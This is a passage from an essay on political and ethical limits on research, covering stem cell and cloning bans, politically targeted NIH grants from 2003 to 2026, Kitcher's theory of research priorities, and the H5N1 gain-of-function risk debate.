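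The objection to embryo research also had an unexpected benefit. The scientist Shinya Yamanaka disliked the idea of destroying embryos, so he looked for another source of versatile cells, and in 2006 he reported how to make them from ordinary mouse cells. Researchers soon did the same with human cells. ZES counts 203 clinical trials worldwide up to 2025 that used human embryonic or reprogrammed cells, and 134 of them used reprogrammed cells. Researchers still need embryonic cells, though some people expected them to become unnecessary. Every German project approved in 2025 used embryonic cells alone, for questions that the commission says can't yet be answered with other cells.

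The German record strongly supports Marchant and Pope on inertia. The government has to report to parliament regularly on the Stem Cell Act and had done so eleven times by 2025, yet parliament has moved the cut-off date only once. Germany's society for gynaecology and obstetrics asked ministers in June 2025 to begin an "overdue" reform of reproductive medicine, and the request was still on the register a year later (Lobbyregister's *Modernisierung der Gesetzgebung zur Fortpflanzungsmedizin* (2025)). By contrast, the recombinant DNA guidelines, which were not law, loosened within a few years. A ban that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce the problem. The American bioethics commission recommended something close to this in 1997, proposing to ban the creation of a child by cloning and reconsider the ban after three to five years. Supporters of a moral rule may reply that it ought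 to be hard to change. That is a fair defence of a rule against destroying embryos, but it doesn't justify keeping a cut-off date that no longer protects any embryos.

Political distortion is the least convincing of the five. Almost everyone in Congress opposed cloning babies, but the two sides disagreed about the moral status of embryos, and so about whether to ban cloning them for research. Elected representatives are supposed to argue about such questions. Congress did still behave strangely. CBHD, a Christian bioethics centre, complained that two rival bills had nearly identical titles but markedly different contents. The House passed the broader ban in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, so no federal statute banned cloning babies. Leaving the rules to scientists would not remove distortion, because they have interests of their own, as Stanford's secret patent plans showed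 at the time of Asilomar.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

Bans on reproductive cloning look like the best counterexample to Marchant and Pope. Dozens of countries have them, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. In the years after Dolly's birth, Severino Antinori, Brigitte Boisselier and Panayiotis Zavos announced that they were ready to do so (*Should the cloning of human beings be prohibited?*). In 2002 Boisselier's company claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never produced any evidence.

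Legal bans don't fully explain the refusal to clone humans, because the United States has kept to it without a federal ban. Cloning is also very hard. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and most cloned mammals die in the womb or soon after birth. A doctor who tried to clone a person would need many women willing to risk failed pregnancies, and could expect disgrace if a child was born ill. Few people want the result enough to take part, since infertile couples have better options. Sex selection was harder to suppress because many parents wanted it and the method was cheap and safe for the mother.

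The ban is also easier to apply than most, because a birth is a definite event and a genetic test can show whether a child is a clone. It also leaves scientists free to study related questions. Scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and others have cloned monkeys. The ban covers only one application, a kind of limit Baltimore would have accepted. A ban on studying how an egg resets the nucleus of an adult cell would have been much harder to define, and might have blocked the work that led to Yamanaka's method.

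Gene editing shows that such a refusal can be fragile. Most scientists agreed that nobody should yet edit the genes of embryos meant for birth, and many countries had laws against it, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had done so. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally. Gene editing, unlike cloning, was already cheap and fairly reliable, so one determined scientist could act against the consensus.

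CBHD lists four objections to reproductive cloning: the safety of the procedure, the destruction of embryos, the effect on relations between parents and children, and the treatment of human life as a product. Safety is the objection most people share, and it could disappear if animal research made cloning reliable. Supporters of the ban would then have to rely on the other three, and the near-universal agreement on the ban might not survive.

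## Grants attacked for their subject, from the 2003 list to the 2025 terminations

A legislature that dislikes a line of research can refuse to fund it, which is much easier than banning it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed cancelling five grants the NIH had already awarded. Four were for research on sexual behaviour, including a study of Asian sex workers and another of ageing men. Toomey thought research on devastating diseases deserved taxpayers' money much more. The House rejected his amendment by two votes.

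### The 2003 list

That October, Republicans in Congress asked the director of the NIH, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants. The next day a committee staffer sent his office the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of whom worked on sexual behaviour, drug use or HIV. The Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. A few weeks later the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, said it had compiled it. Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list. The reviewers found all of them scientifically sound, and nobody lost funding.

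In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner studied what the researchers did next. She interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, used their answers to write a questionnaire, and sent it to all 162 people whose grants had been attacked. Eighty-two (51 per cent) completed it.

Of those who answered, 51 per cent had since removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." NIH staff often recommended the changes, and most of the researchers considered them cosmetic.

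Twenty-four per cent changed more than their wording. Seventeen per cent dropped studies, or chose not to renew them, because they or their administrators thought the work had become politically unviable. The other 7 per cent reframed their studies. One switched from research on single people with minority sexual preferences to research on sexual health in monogamous, married heterosexual couples. Kempner writes in the abstract that a quarter eliminated entire topics, but that figure includes those who only reframed their work. Four researchers changed careers, one of them by leaving the country.

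Most respondents (55 per cent) thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34 per cent thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner thinks the figures differ because respondents expected careful wording to protect them. About a tenth felt proud to be on the list, but even those who said the attack had strengthened their commitment censored their applications.

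Half the researchers on the list did not answer, and those who had changed their plans may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the others changed anything, 42 of the 162 researchers (26 per cent) reworded their applications and 14 (9 per cent) dropped studies. A greater weakness is that Kempner had no comparison group. As she acknowledges, scientists often abandon projects and adapt their proposals to funders, and she had to rely on people's own accounts of why they had done so. She also could not tell whether anyone else took up the abandoned questions.

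Even so, the list seems to have changed what some scientists studied, though Congress had disowned it and nobody lost a grant because of it. This supports Baltimore's prediction that scientists would avoid areas where officials judged their work.

### Anticipated punishment

Some researchers already avoided certain subjects before the list appeared. *Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) analysed interviews that Kempner held in 2002 and 2003 with 41 of the 95 academics the team had approached. The 41 were mostly microbiologists, neuroscientists, sociologists, psychologists and drug and alcohol researchers.

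Of the 41 respondents, 28 (68 per cent) agreed that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. But 23 (56 per cent) agreed that society has the right to limit what scientists study and how they do it, so at least ten agreed with both statements. They may have had different things in mind for each statement, because most respondents accepted rules that protect the people they study but opposed limits on findings. Thirty-seven disagreed that a journal should reject a paper because its results clash with social norms. The second statement covered both topics and methods, so we can't tell how many respondents would accept limits on topics alone.

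When Kempner asked researchers what constrained their own work, they most often mentioned anticipating punishment. A drug researcher knew that paying cocaine users for clean urine samples worked very well, but his group avoided studying it because he could imagine the story on the front page of the local paper. A microbiologist avoided research with primates for fear of animal rights activists. Researchers also learned what to avoid from stories about colleagues who had lost funding or left the field.

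Academics also enforced limits on each other. Sixteen of the 41 said they or their colleagues had decided not to pursue or publish something because it contradicted the accepted views of their discipline. One sociologist would not study genetics and IQ even with a billion dollars available. A microbiologist said nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant on the genetics of race, but Kempner and colleagues point out that other scientists were actively interested in the subject. Researchers who fear punishment can therefore avoid work that their colleagues would have tolerated.

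The sample is too small to give reliable percentages. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error on the 56 per cent would be about 15 points either way, so the true figure might easily be below half. The sample also wasn't random. Most of the academics came from top-ranked universities, more than half of those approached did not take part, and researchers whose careers had ended in controversy were no longer there to interview. The interviews are better evidence of how people come to avoid a subject than of how many do.

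Later surveys suggest that pressure from colleagues is common. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, the more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on every controversial conclusion they were asked about. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which between 9 and 25 per cent of academics, and 43 per cent of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings. So leaving the choice of questions to scientists, as Polanyi wanted, would protect them from politicians but still leave them exposed to pressure from colleagues.

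### The 2025 terminations

In January 2025 President Trump began signing executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, which aim to help underrepresented groups. Federal agencies then cancelled far more research grants than Toomey had ever proposed cancelling. Seventeen researchers who later sued the NIH said in their complaint, Protect Democracy's *Salles v. National Institutes of Health* (2026), that it had cancelled more than four thousand. Any total depends on whether it includes grants that courts later restored. Grant Witness, the independent project that tracks cancelled grants, lists some separately as "possibly reinstated", according to *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*.

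The University of California alone lost more than $900 million in grants between January and July 2025 and later recovered most of it, according to CalMatters' *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026). *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* reports that more than 380 clinical trials were disrupted and that an interruption can ruin a trial even if its funding is restored.

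The agencies told researchers in form letters that their projects no longer fitted agency priorities. Higher Ed Dive's *Ctrl+F* reported that, in the California litigation, agencies acknowledged cutting grants which "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". They had found these grants mainly by keyword search. The National Science Foundation took its keywords, which included "biases", "clean energy" and "historically", from a 2024 report in which Senator Ted Cruz accused it of politicising science. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*, the Defense Department also searched for "solar", "wind" and "pollution control". Four agencies told the court that they had avoided assessing each grant individually.

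The searches caught research unrelated to DEI, including a study of how the diversity of leaves affects the insects that colonise a stream. The NIH cancelled a $36 million dementia grant because of its focus on diversity, which the first Trump administration had required of applicants. The agency restored the money after CalMatters reported this. *US keywords* records that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, asked ChatGPT whether each humanities grant related "at all to DEI" and told it to answer in under 120 characters. A federal court in New York later declared the humanities grant terminations unlawful.

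Baltimore had warned that attempts to steer research disrupt much more than their target, and the leaf study is an example. But anybody who read the application would have noticed the mistake, so the case is better evidence of carelessness than of a limit on what a funder can do. A careful official could have spared the leaf study and still cancelled every study of racism and health.

The administration said that it was setting priorities, which normally means moving money from one subject to another. But the National Science Foundation told the court that it had not reallocated the cancelled funds to other projects, so at least at first it was slowing some subjects without speeding up any others. Congress kept control of the overall pace of biomedical research while the executive changed its direction. Trump had asked for a 40 per cent cut to the NIH for 2026, but in February 2026 Congress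 gave the agency a small increase.

### What the courts decided

The first major ruling against the NIH came in June 2025, when William Young, a federal judge in Boston, called its grant terminations "void and illegal". He also said they discriminated against racial minorities and LGBTQ people, as Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*. He struck down the internal guidance behind the terminations and ordered the agency to restore the grants.

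In August 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four to block the part of his order that restored the grants, and five to four to leave in place the part that struck down the NIH's guidance. Amy Coney Barrett was the only justice who supported both results. Researchers who wanted their money back would have to go to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government and usually awards money rather than ordering an agency to resume a project.

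At the end of 2025 the NIH agreed to resume normal review of applications that it had stalled or refused. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he couldn't cut the grants that courts had restored but that they "no longer meet NIH priorities" and would not be renewed, according to Black Enterprise's *NIH Agrees To Resume Grants Considerations Stalled By Trump Orders*. In July 2026 another judge in Boston, Indira Talwani, ruled for a coalition of states that the government can't cancel existing grants just because its priorities have changed. She read the regulation on "agency priorities" as referring mainly to the priorities in force when the agency made the award, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials can't revoke grants due to new agency goals*. In November she refused to suspend her ruling during the government's appeal, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay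 Grant Termination Ruling*.

In May 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the California researchers, holding that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment's ban on viewpoint discrimination, which means treating people differently because of the opinions they express. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, and no justice dissented. This leaves the researchers' grants in place while their case continues, but it sets no national precedent. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* gives the government's estimate that only about $59 million remained to be paid on the grants still in dispute.

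### Control over new grants

These rulings protect existing grants much better than future ones. An August 2025 executive order directed agencies to have senior political appointees review new grants, to ensure that each advances the president's priorities where applicable, and to treat peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. By June 2026 the government had proposed a new grant rule, and Kerich (2026) reported scientists' concerns about it in *Scientists warn proposed Trump-era grant rule could threaten health disparities research*.

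In August 2026 the NIH also suggested replacing the numerical scores from peer review with three broad categories. According to Mondaq's *End Of The Score*, every application in the top quarter would be labelled "most competitive". An official who chose the twentieth-best of a hundred applications over the best one would no longer have to explain ignoring the scores.

The researchers who sued the NIH in September 2026 allege that it now screens existing grants and new applications for 235 terms, including "gender", "equity" and "climate change", and makes researchers remove them or lose funding. One of them, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, says she had to describe more than fifteen years of work on gender equity and sexual harassment without using "gender", "equity" or "sexual". No court had ruled on these claims by mid-November. Bhattacharya denies that a list of banned words exists and has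 said that asking staff to remove words is against his orders.

The titles of NIH grants normally stay the same from year to year. The biochemist Jeremy Berg compared the 2024 and 2025 titles of 777 renewed grants and found that specific words had been removed from many of them. He published the comparison in the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*. The foundation campaigns against the administration's science policy, but anyone can check the titles in the NIH's public database.

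In 2003 researchers removed words to protect themselves, sometimes on the advice of NIH staff. If the allegations are right, the agency now demands that they do so. The research can stay the same when the wording changes, but the government uses titles and abstracts to calculate how much it spends on a subject. According to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026), the NIH's 2025 reviews changed what the government counts as minority health research, even where funding continued.

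Rewording grants also may not protect everyone. Grants for research on sexual and gender minorities were terminated about 38 percentage points more often than their number of flagged words would predict, compared with 3 points for research on Hispanic populations. This suggests that officials selected some grants for termination because of the people being studied.

Self-censorship has apparently spread to work that the government doesn't fund. *Science under Threat* (2026) compared economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with economists at universities that don't. After the crackdown, the first group used the flagged words less, even in papers that acknowledged no federal grant. The change in vocabulary can't show whether the economists dropped any questions, and the study's estimates of how much research they produced are too imprecise to settle that.

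### Who may set priorities

The administration's case starts from the grants being public money. Voters choose a president partly for his priorities, and someone has to decide between cancer and climate research. The Supreme Court has long allowed the government to fund one activity and not another. In 1991 it let the government pay for family planning on condition that clinics did not use the money to counsel patients about abortion. Government lawyers argued that the California ruling would "hamstring every future administration" that wanted to subsidise projects in line with its policies, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. Politics also shaped the earlier system, because the NIH had built up its diversity programmes over decades with both support and pressure from Congress.

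The plaintiffs in the NIH case accept that the government may set priorities and choose among competing proposals, but they deny that it may use its money to silence a point of view. The appeals court in the California case made the same distinction, objecting that the agencies had cancelled individual grants in existing programmes "based on the perceived viewpoints of individual speakers."

The difference is clearest in research on gender dysphoria, the distress some people feel when their sex doesn't match their sense of themselves. A government that stopped funding all research on treating it would be choosing a subject. But Higher Ed Dive's *Researchers sue NIH alleging unconstitutional grant screening process* reports that Bhattacharya issued guidance in August 2025 that called research on the harms of puberty suppression, hormones and surgery more promising than research on them as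 treatments. A funder that pays people to look for harm and not for benefit will mostly find harm, whatever the truth is. Baltimore meant this when he wrote that ideology assumes answers. The NIH softened that part of the guidance in July 2026.

The same guidance ruled out research that attributes poor health to "poorly measured factors like systemic racism." Poor measurement is a legitimate reason to reject an application, and reviewers can check for it. But according to the plaintiffs, the July version told researchers not to mention systemic racism at all, which would exclude even a study that measured it well.

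Defenders of academic freedom have made a broader version of this reply for a century. *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (Sokal 2026) quotes the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy, who wrote in 1930 that a university cannot seek new truths if its researchers' conclusions must agree with the beliefs of the people who pay for it. Lovejoy would let the profession judge a researcher's methods but not the conclusions. This is a good argument against choosing grants by their likely results, but it does not settle how much a government should spend on dementia research.

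The administration's case is therefore strongest for new programmes, where officials can announce a priority and let anyone apply. It is much weaker for cancelling a grant halfway through, because the public has already paid for half the study and may get nothing from it.

### Kitcher's informed citizens

Neither side in the lawsuits explains how the public should set its priorities. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a standard in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He opposed leaving the agenda to scientists, because they tend to overvalue their own questions, and opposed deciding it by a simple vote, because most people don't know what research could achieve.

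Kitcher imagines a group representing the different outlooks in a society. Its members start with what they already want from science. Experts explain which questions are open and what answering them might make possible, and the members revise their wishes. Each member then hears what the others need and why, and revises again. They try to agree on a list of priorities, and vote if they can't. Experts estimate how likely each project is to succeed, and the group rules out methods that would violate anyone's rights. Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what such a group would choose.

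This group is a standard for judging real institutions, and he did not expect anyone to convene it for every budget. Neither side in the 2025 dispute meets that standard. The voters who elected Trump had not heard from experts about dementia trials or been asked about research on leaves. The peer reviewers who approved the original grants had not consulted the public either. The patients who helped choose breast cancer projects for the Army came closer, although they represented only one group of sick people.

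One objection is that nobody knows what these imaginary citizens would decide, so every faction can claim their support. Polanyi would add that experts can't tell the citizens what research will lead to. The standard is more useful for criticising a procedure than for choosing a project. It gives a clear reason to object to a keyword search, because nobody learned anything about the research before cancelling it.

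### When a question may do harm

Kitcher's other argument concerns questions that informed citizens might want to leave alone. His main example was research into whether some races or one of the sexes have less natural ability for certain kinds of work. People have since raised similar worries about software that claims to read a person's sexual orientation from a photograph. Kitcher assumed the scientific question about natural ability was open, but argued that investigating it could still be wrong because of two imbalances in an already prejudiced society.

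Where many people half believe that a group is inferior, they will treat weak or mixed findings as proof. Members of the group lose support and opportunities if people come to think that science has confirmed the prejudice, but gain little if the research refutes it, because prejudiced people are hard to persuade.

An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose a study has a 10 per cent chance of supporting the prejudice, which would lower the group's welfare by 10 units, and a 90 per cent chance of counting against it, which would raise the group's welfare by 1 unit. The expected loss is only 0.1 units. If the public misreads a fifth of the results that count against the prejudice as supporting it, the chance of harm rises to 28 per cent and the expected loss to about 2 units.

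Defenders of free inquiry often appeal to John Stuart Mill, but Kitcher thought Mill valued free inquiry because it helps people choose and pursue their own way of life. On that reading, Mill's reason for protecting inquiry counts against research that takes that freedom away from people who already have less of it.

The conclusion depends heavily on the gain being small. If a refutation were worth 5 units instead of 1, the same study would be expected to help the group, even with the misreading. Research of this kind has sometimes had unexpected benefits. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn was looking for evidence against the psychologist Arthur Jensen's claims about race and intelligence when he found that average IQ scores had risen greatly over a few generations, too fast for genetic change to be the cause. The finding showed how strongly environment can affect the scores,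 and Flynn might not have looked if Jensen had not made his claims.

Much of the research that the government cancelled in 2025 was meant to help disadvantaged groups, so Kitcher's argument does not support those terminations. But officials who believe that research on systemic racism turns citizens against each other could make an argument of the same form, that studying the question does more harm than good. The argument then depends on who judges the harm, which was Baltimore's earlier worry about ideology.

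Kitcher thought that researchers have a moral duty to leave such questions alone, but he did not want a ban. He argued that a ban would make matters worse, because people who suspected that a group was inferior would conclude that the authorities were hiding the proof.

A voluntary refusal has some of the same problems. If conscientious scientists avoid a subject, only those who don't mind the harm will work on it, and nobody competent will check their results. The refusal can also arouse suspicion if the public hears about it. Someone who learned that a sociologist would not study genetics and IQ for a billion dollars might reasonably wonder what the sociologist expected to find.

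## Dangerous pathogens: influenza experiments and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams of virologists reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo. Both worked under an NIH grant, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. More than half of the few people known to have caught H5N1 had died. They had probably caught it from infected birds, since the virus did not spread between people, but health officials feared it might mutate and start to do so. The teams wanted to know whether it could, and they used ferrets because flu spreads among them much as it does among people.

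The influenza experiments alarmed people because the only way to prove that such a virus was possible was to make one, which might escape, and because someone might use the papers to make it again. Few people minded the answer itself, whereas those who avoid research on race and intelligence usually fear what the public would do with the answer.

### Whether to publish

American officials referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on dual-use research (research whose results can be used for both good and harm). The board could not order changes, but it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details that would help someone misuse them. In March 2012, after the teams had revised the papers, it voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's in full and twelve to six in favor of publishing Fouchier's.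 Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the dispute exposed a larger gap, the lack of a general United States policy on making pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

Controlling publication was a poor substitute for such a policy. The viruses already existed, so censoring the papers would have done nothing to prevent an accident. It would also have kept the details from many of the people who monitor bird flu for dangerous changes, whom the work was partly meant to help.

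In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, while still defending the work as safe and important. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers decided for themselves when to end it. They stopped after the experiments that caused the alarm, mainly to allow time for debate and for governments to respond, whereas the biologists who called for a moratorium before Asilomar had stopped to find out whether certain experiments were safe.

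### Rules that listed pathogens

The first American rule, in March 2012, listed fifteen pathogens and toxins and seven experimental effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A project needed extra review if it involved an item from each list. The rule would have applied to the ferret experiments, but it held research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as much less dangerous research.

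In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent agency, added a stricter rule for projects likely to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals. Officials above NIH had to approve each project, which also had to meet seven conditions. Epstein considers the first condition the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. It requires that the virus be one that could evolve naturally. Studying such a virus in advance could help people prepare for it, whereas research on a virus that would never evolve naturally creates the danger it is supposed to protect against.

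This rule covered only one kind of flu. Around the same time, Chinese health authorities reported deaths from another, H7N9, and the department had to extend the rule that August.

Then several accidents came to light in 2014. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead, someone had found vials of smallpox virus that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier, and H5N1 had contaminated a culture of milder flu. None of these accidents involved an enhanced pathogen, but they happened at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where safety should have been best.

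That October the government stopped funding research likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the lung diseases SARS and MERS, more transmissible or more harmful in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, though agencies could exempt urgently necessary work. It potentially affected about eighteen NIH projects. Even supporters of the pause were unsure whether all the coronavirus work it covered was the kind they feared.

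### Estimating the danger

Two of those supporters, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), tried to estimate the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches an engineered flu virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world, and by the number of people who would die.

Reports to the CDC from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year for each laboratory. Models of how an outbreak might begin gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infection would spread out of control. Together these figures imply a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance each year that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic.

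Past flu pandemics infected between 24 and 38 per cent of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected would die. The upper figure is close to the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. With a world population of 7 billion, they estimated that a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

The lower figure of 2 million appears to be a slip, since 24 per cent of 7 billion is 1.68 billion and 1 per cent of that is about 17 million. The slip doesn't seem to affect their final estimate of between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, because 0.01 per cent of 17 million is about 2,000 after rounding. But others have repeated the 2 million, as in a passage quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis.

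An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is an average. In nearly every year nobody would die, but in a very rare year millions would.

They also used a second set of data from the laboratories of one NIH institute, where workers had caught three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work. Using this rate, they expected between 10,000 and more than 10 million deaths for each year that one person works full time on such a virus.

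### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that these rates were for ordinary laboratories and that his own laboratory in Rotterdam was much safer. None of the infections reported to the CDC had involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be less than one in 70,000 worker-years. He then assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs made infection at least ten times less likely. Vaccinating the staff cut the risk by a further 65 per cent, and giving them antiviral drugs after any exposure cut the remaining risk by 80 per cent. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

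He reduced the chance of spread even more. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, and by 100 again because the laboratory would quarantine anyone who might have been exposed. He then halved it because the engineered viruses spread less well between ferrets than pandemic flu does. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less often than once every 33 billion years.

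| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | below 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both, per laboratory-year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | below 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The upper estimates in the last row differ by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier's infection rate is 2,000 times lower than his critics' and his estimated chance of spread is 20,000 times lower, so the chance of spread accounts for more of the gap. With the NIH institute's data, the infection rate accounts for more, because one infection per hundred worker-years is about 100,000 times Fouchier's rate. The gap does not reflect any difference in estimated deaths. Fouchier also thought his critics' figures for deaths were unrealistic, partly because nobody records mild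 cases of H5N1, but he gave no figure of his own.

### Whose numbers to believe

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets,"* Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's tenfold risk reduction for the laboratory's precautions and 100-fold reduction for quarantine arbitrary, because he had no data for either. They estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious, and only if the drugs worked against the new strain and were given in time. They also said he had counted some protection twice, because many workers in the original reports had been vaccinated and treated promptly.

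They also had a good answer to his point about viruses. By a standard statistical rule, finding no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a true rate as high as three in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent, not much lower than the 0.2 per cent they had used. Viral infections had occurred in laboratories in other countries. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

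Another problem with Fouchier's method is that quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Even if quarantine and drugs stopped all the others, the chance of spread would still be between 0.5 and 6 per cent, which is 2,000 times Fouchier's figure. Vaccination would lower that chance somewhat, but better quarantine would make no difference. The accidents of 2014 show that people do miss exposures. CDC workers had sent material out of high-containment laboratories believing it was harmless, and the sending laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who received it.

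Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory is safer than an average one, and his critics agreed that an estimate should allow for that. They also admitted that their figures could be too high, since a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. Fouchier used the same point to argue that the danger was small. But public health agencies had been watching for the changes he found because they might signal a danger to people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that only a quarter of such ferret viruses are dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter as large, but three out of four warnings based on the research would be false alarms. So if the viruses are unlikely to harm people, making them is less useful as well as less risky.

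The government commissioned its own analysis from a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident with this type of research in the United States causing a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent a year. Fourteen laboratories worldwide were doing this kind of flu research in 2017. If a quarter of them were American, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures would imply a chance of about 0.04 to 0.4 per cent a year for the country, overlapping Gryphon's range. On the same assumption, Fouchier's highest figure would be less than one hundred-thousandth of Gryphon's lowest. The comparison is rough, because Gryphon did not count exactly the same work, but it suggests that the risk was real and that Fouchier's critics' upper estimates were too high.

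Scientists often say that nobody can foresee the benefits of research. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted this, but replied that the research a funder could support instead might also have unforeseen benefits. This is a strong reply to a defence that Polanyi and Baltimore both relied on, because unpredictable benefits are a good reason to fund science in general but no reason to prefer a dangerous experiment to a safe one.

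### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 policy that ended the pause dropped the list of viruses and covered any project likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the researchers started with. Some researchers objected that they couldn't know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that judging a project only afterward makes no sense, since scientists would have to finish an experiment to learn whether they should have done it.

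The Department of Health and Human Services adopted the policy that December and reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. It approved two after changes, paid for only the less dangerous part of another and rejected the fourth. Epstein says this surprised people who had helped write the rules. In one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Unless that explains why so many said yes, most of the research was escaping review.

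The policy also exempted vaccine development and the monitoring of natural outbreaks, even if the work produced a dangerous pathogen. Its "highly virulent" standard was demanding, but a virus can cause a devastating pandemic while killing a small share of the people it infects, as the virus that causes COVID-19 did. In 2023 the advisory board recommended including pathogens that were only moderately virulent.

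By then there was a bitter political argument over work that NIH had helped fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, where researchers made hybrids of bat coronaviruses. NIH had decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 policy covered the project, though it told the researchers to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Rand Paul insisted that this was gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Epstein thinks Paul used the term for any work that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that the policy required officials to review. According to NIH, the viruses in the project were too different genetically to have become the one that causes COVID-19. As of 2025, there was no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory or with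 infected animals.

A new policy in May 2024 lowered the standard for virulence and removed the two exemptions. It also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, and Epstein could find no explanation for this. Under the new policy, a researcher could argue that the knowledge gained from making a virus that would never arise in nature might one day be worth the risk. The policy never took effect as planned. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, it was due to start on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

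### The funding ban

Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), called for suspending funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. It defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible, seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, and could have "significant societal consequences." The outcomes resemble the seven effects in the 2012 rule, but the order left out the list of fifteen pathogens and toxins that had limited that rule's scope. It also did not require that a pathogen be able to cause a pandemic.

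As a result, the order covered work very different from the ferret experiments. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. But one of the seven outcomes is making an agent resistant to a useful treatment, and scientists who study how tuberculosis resists antibiotics may well have to create resistant strains. Officials also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

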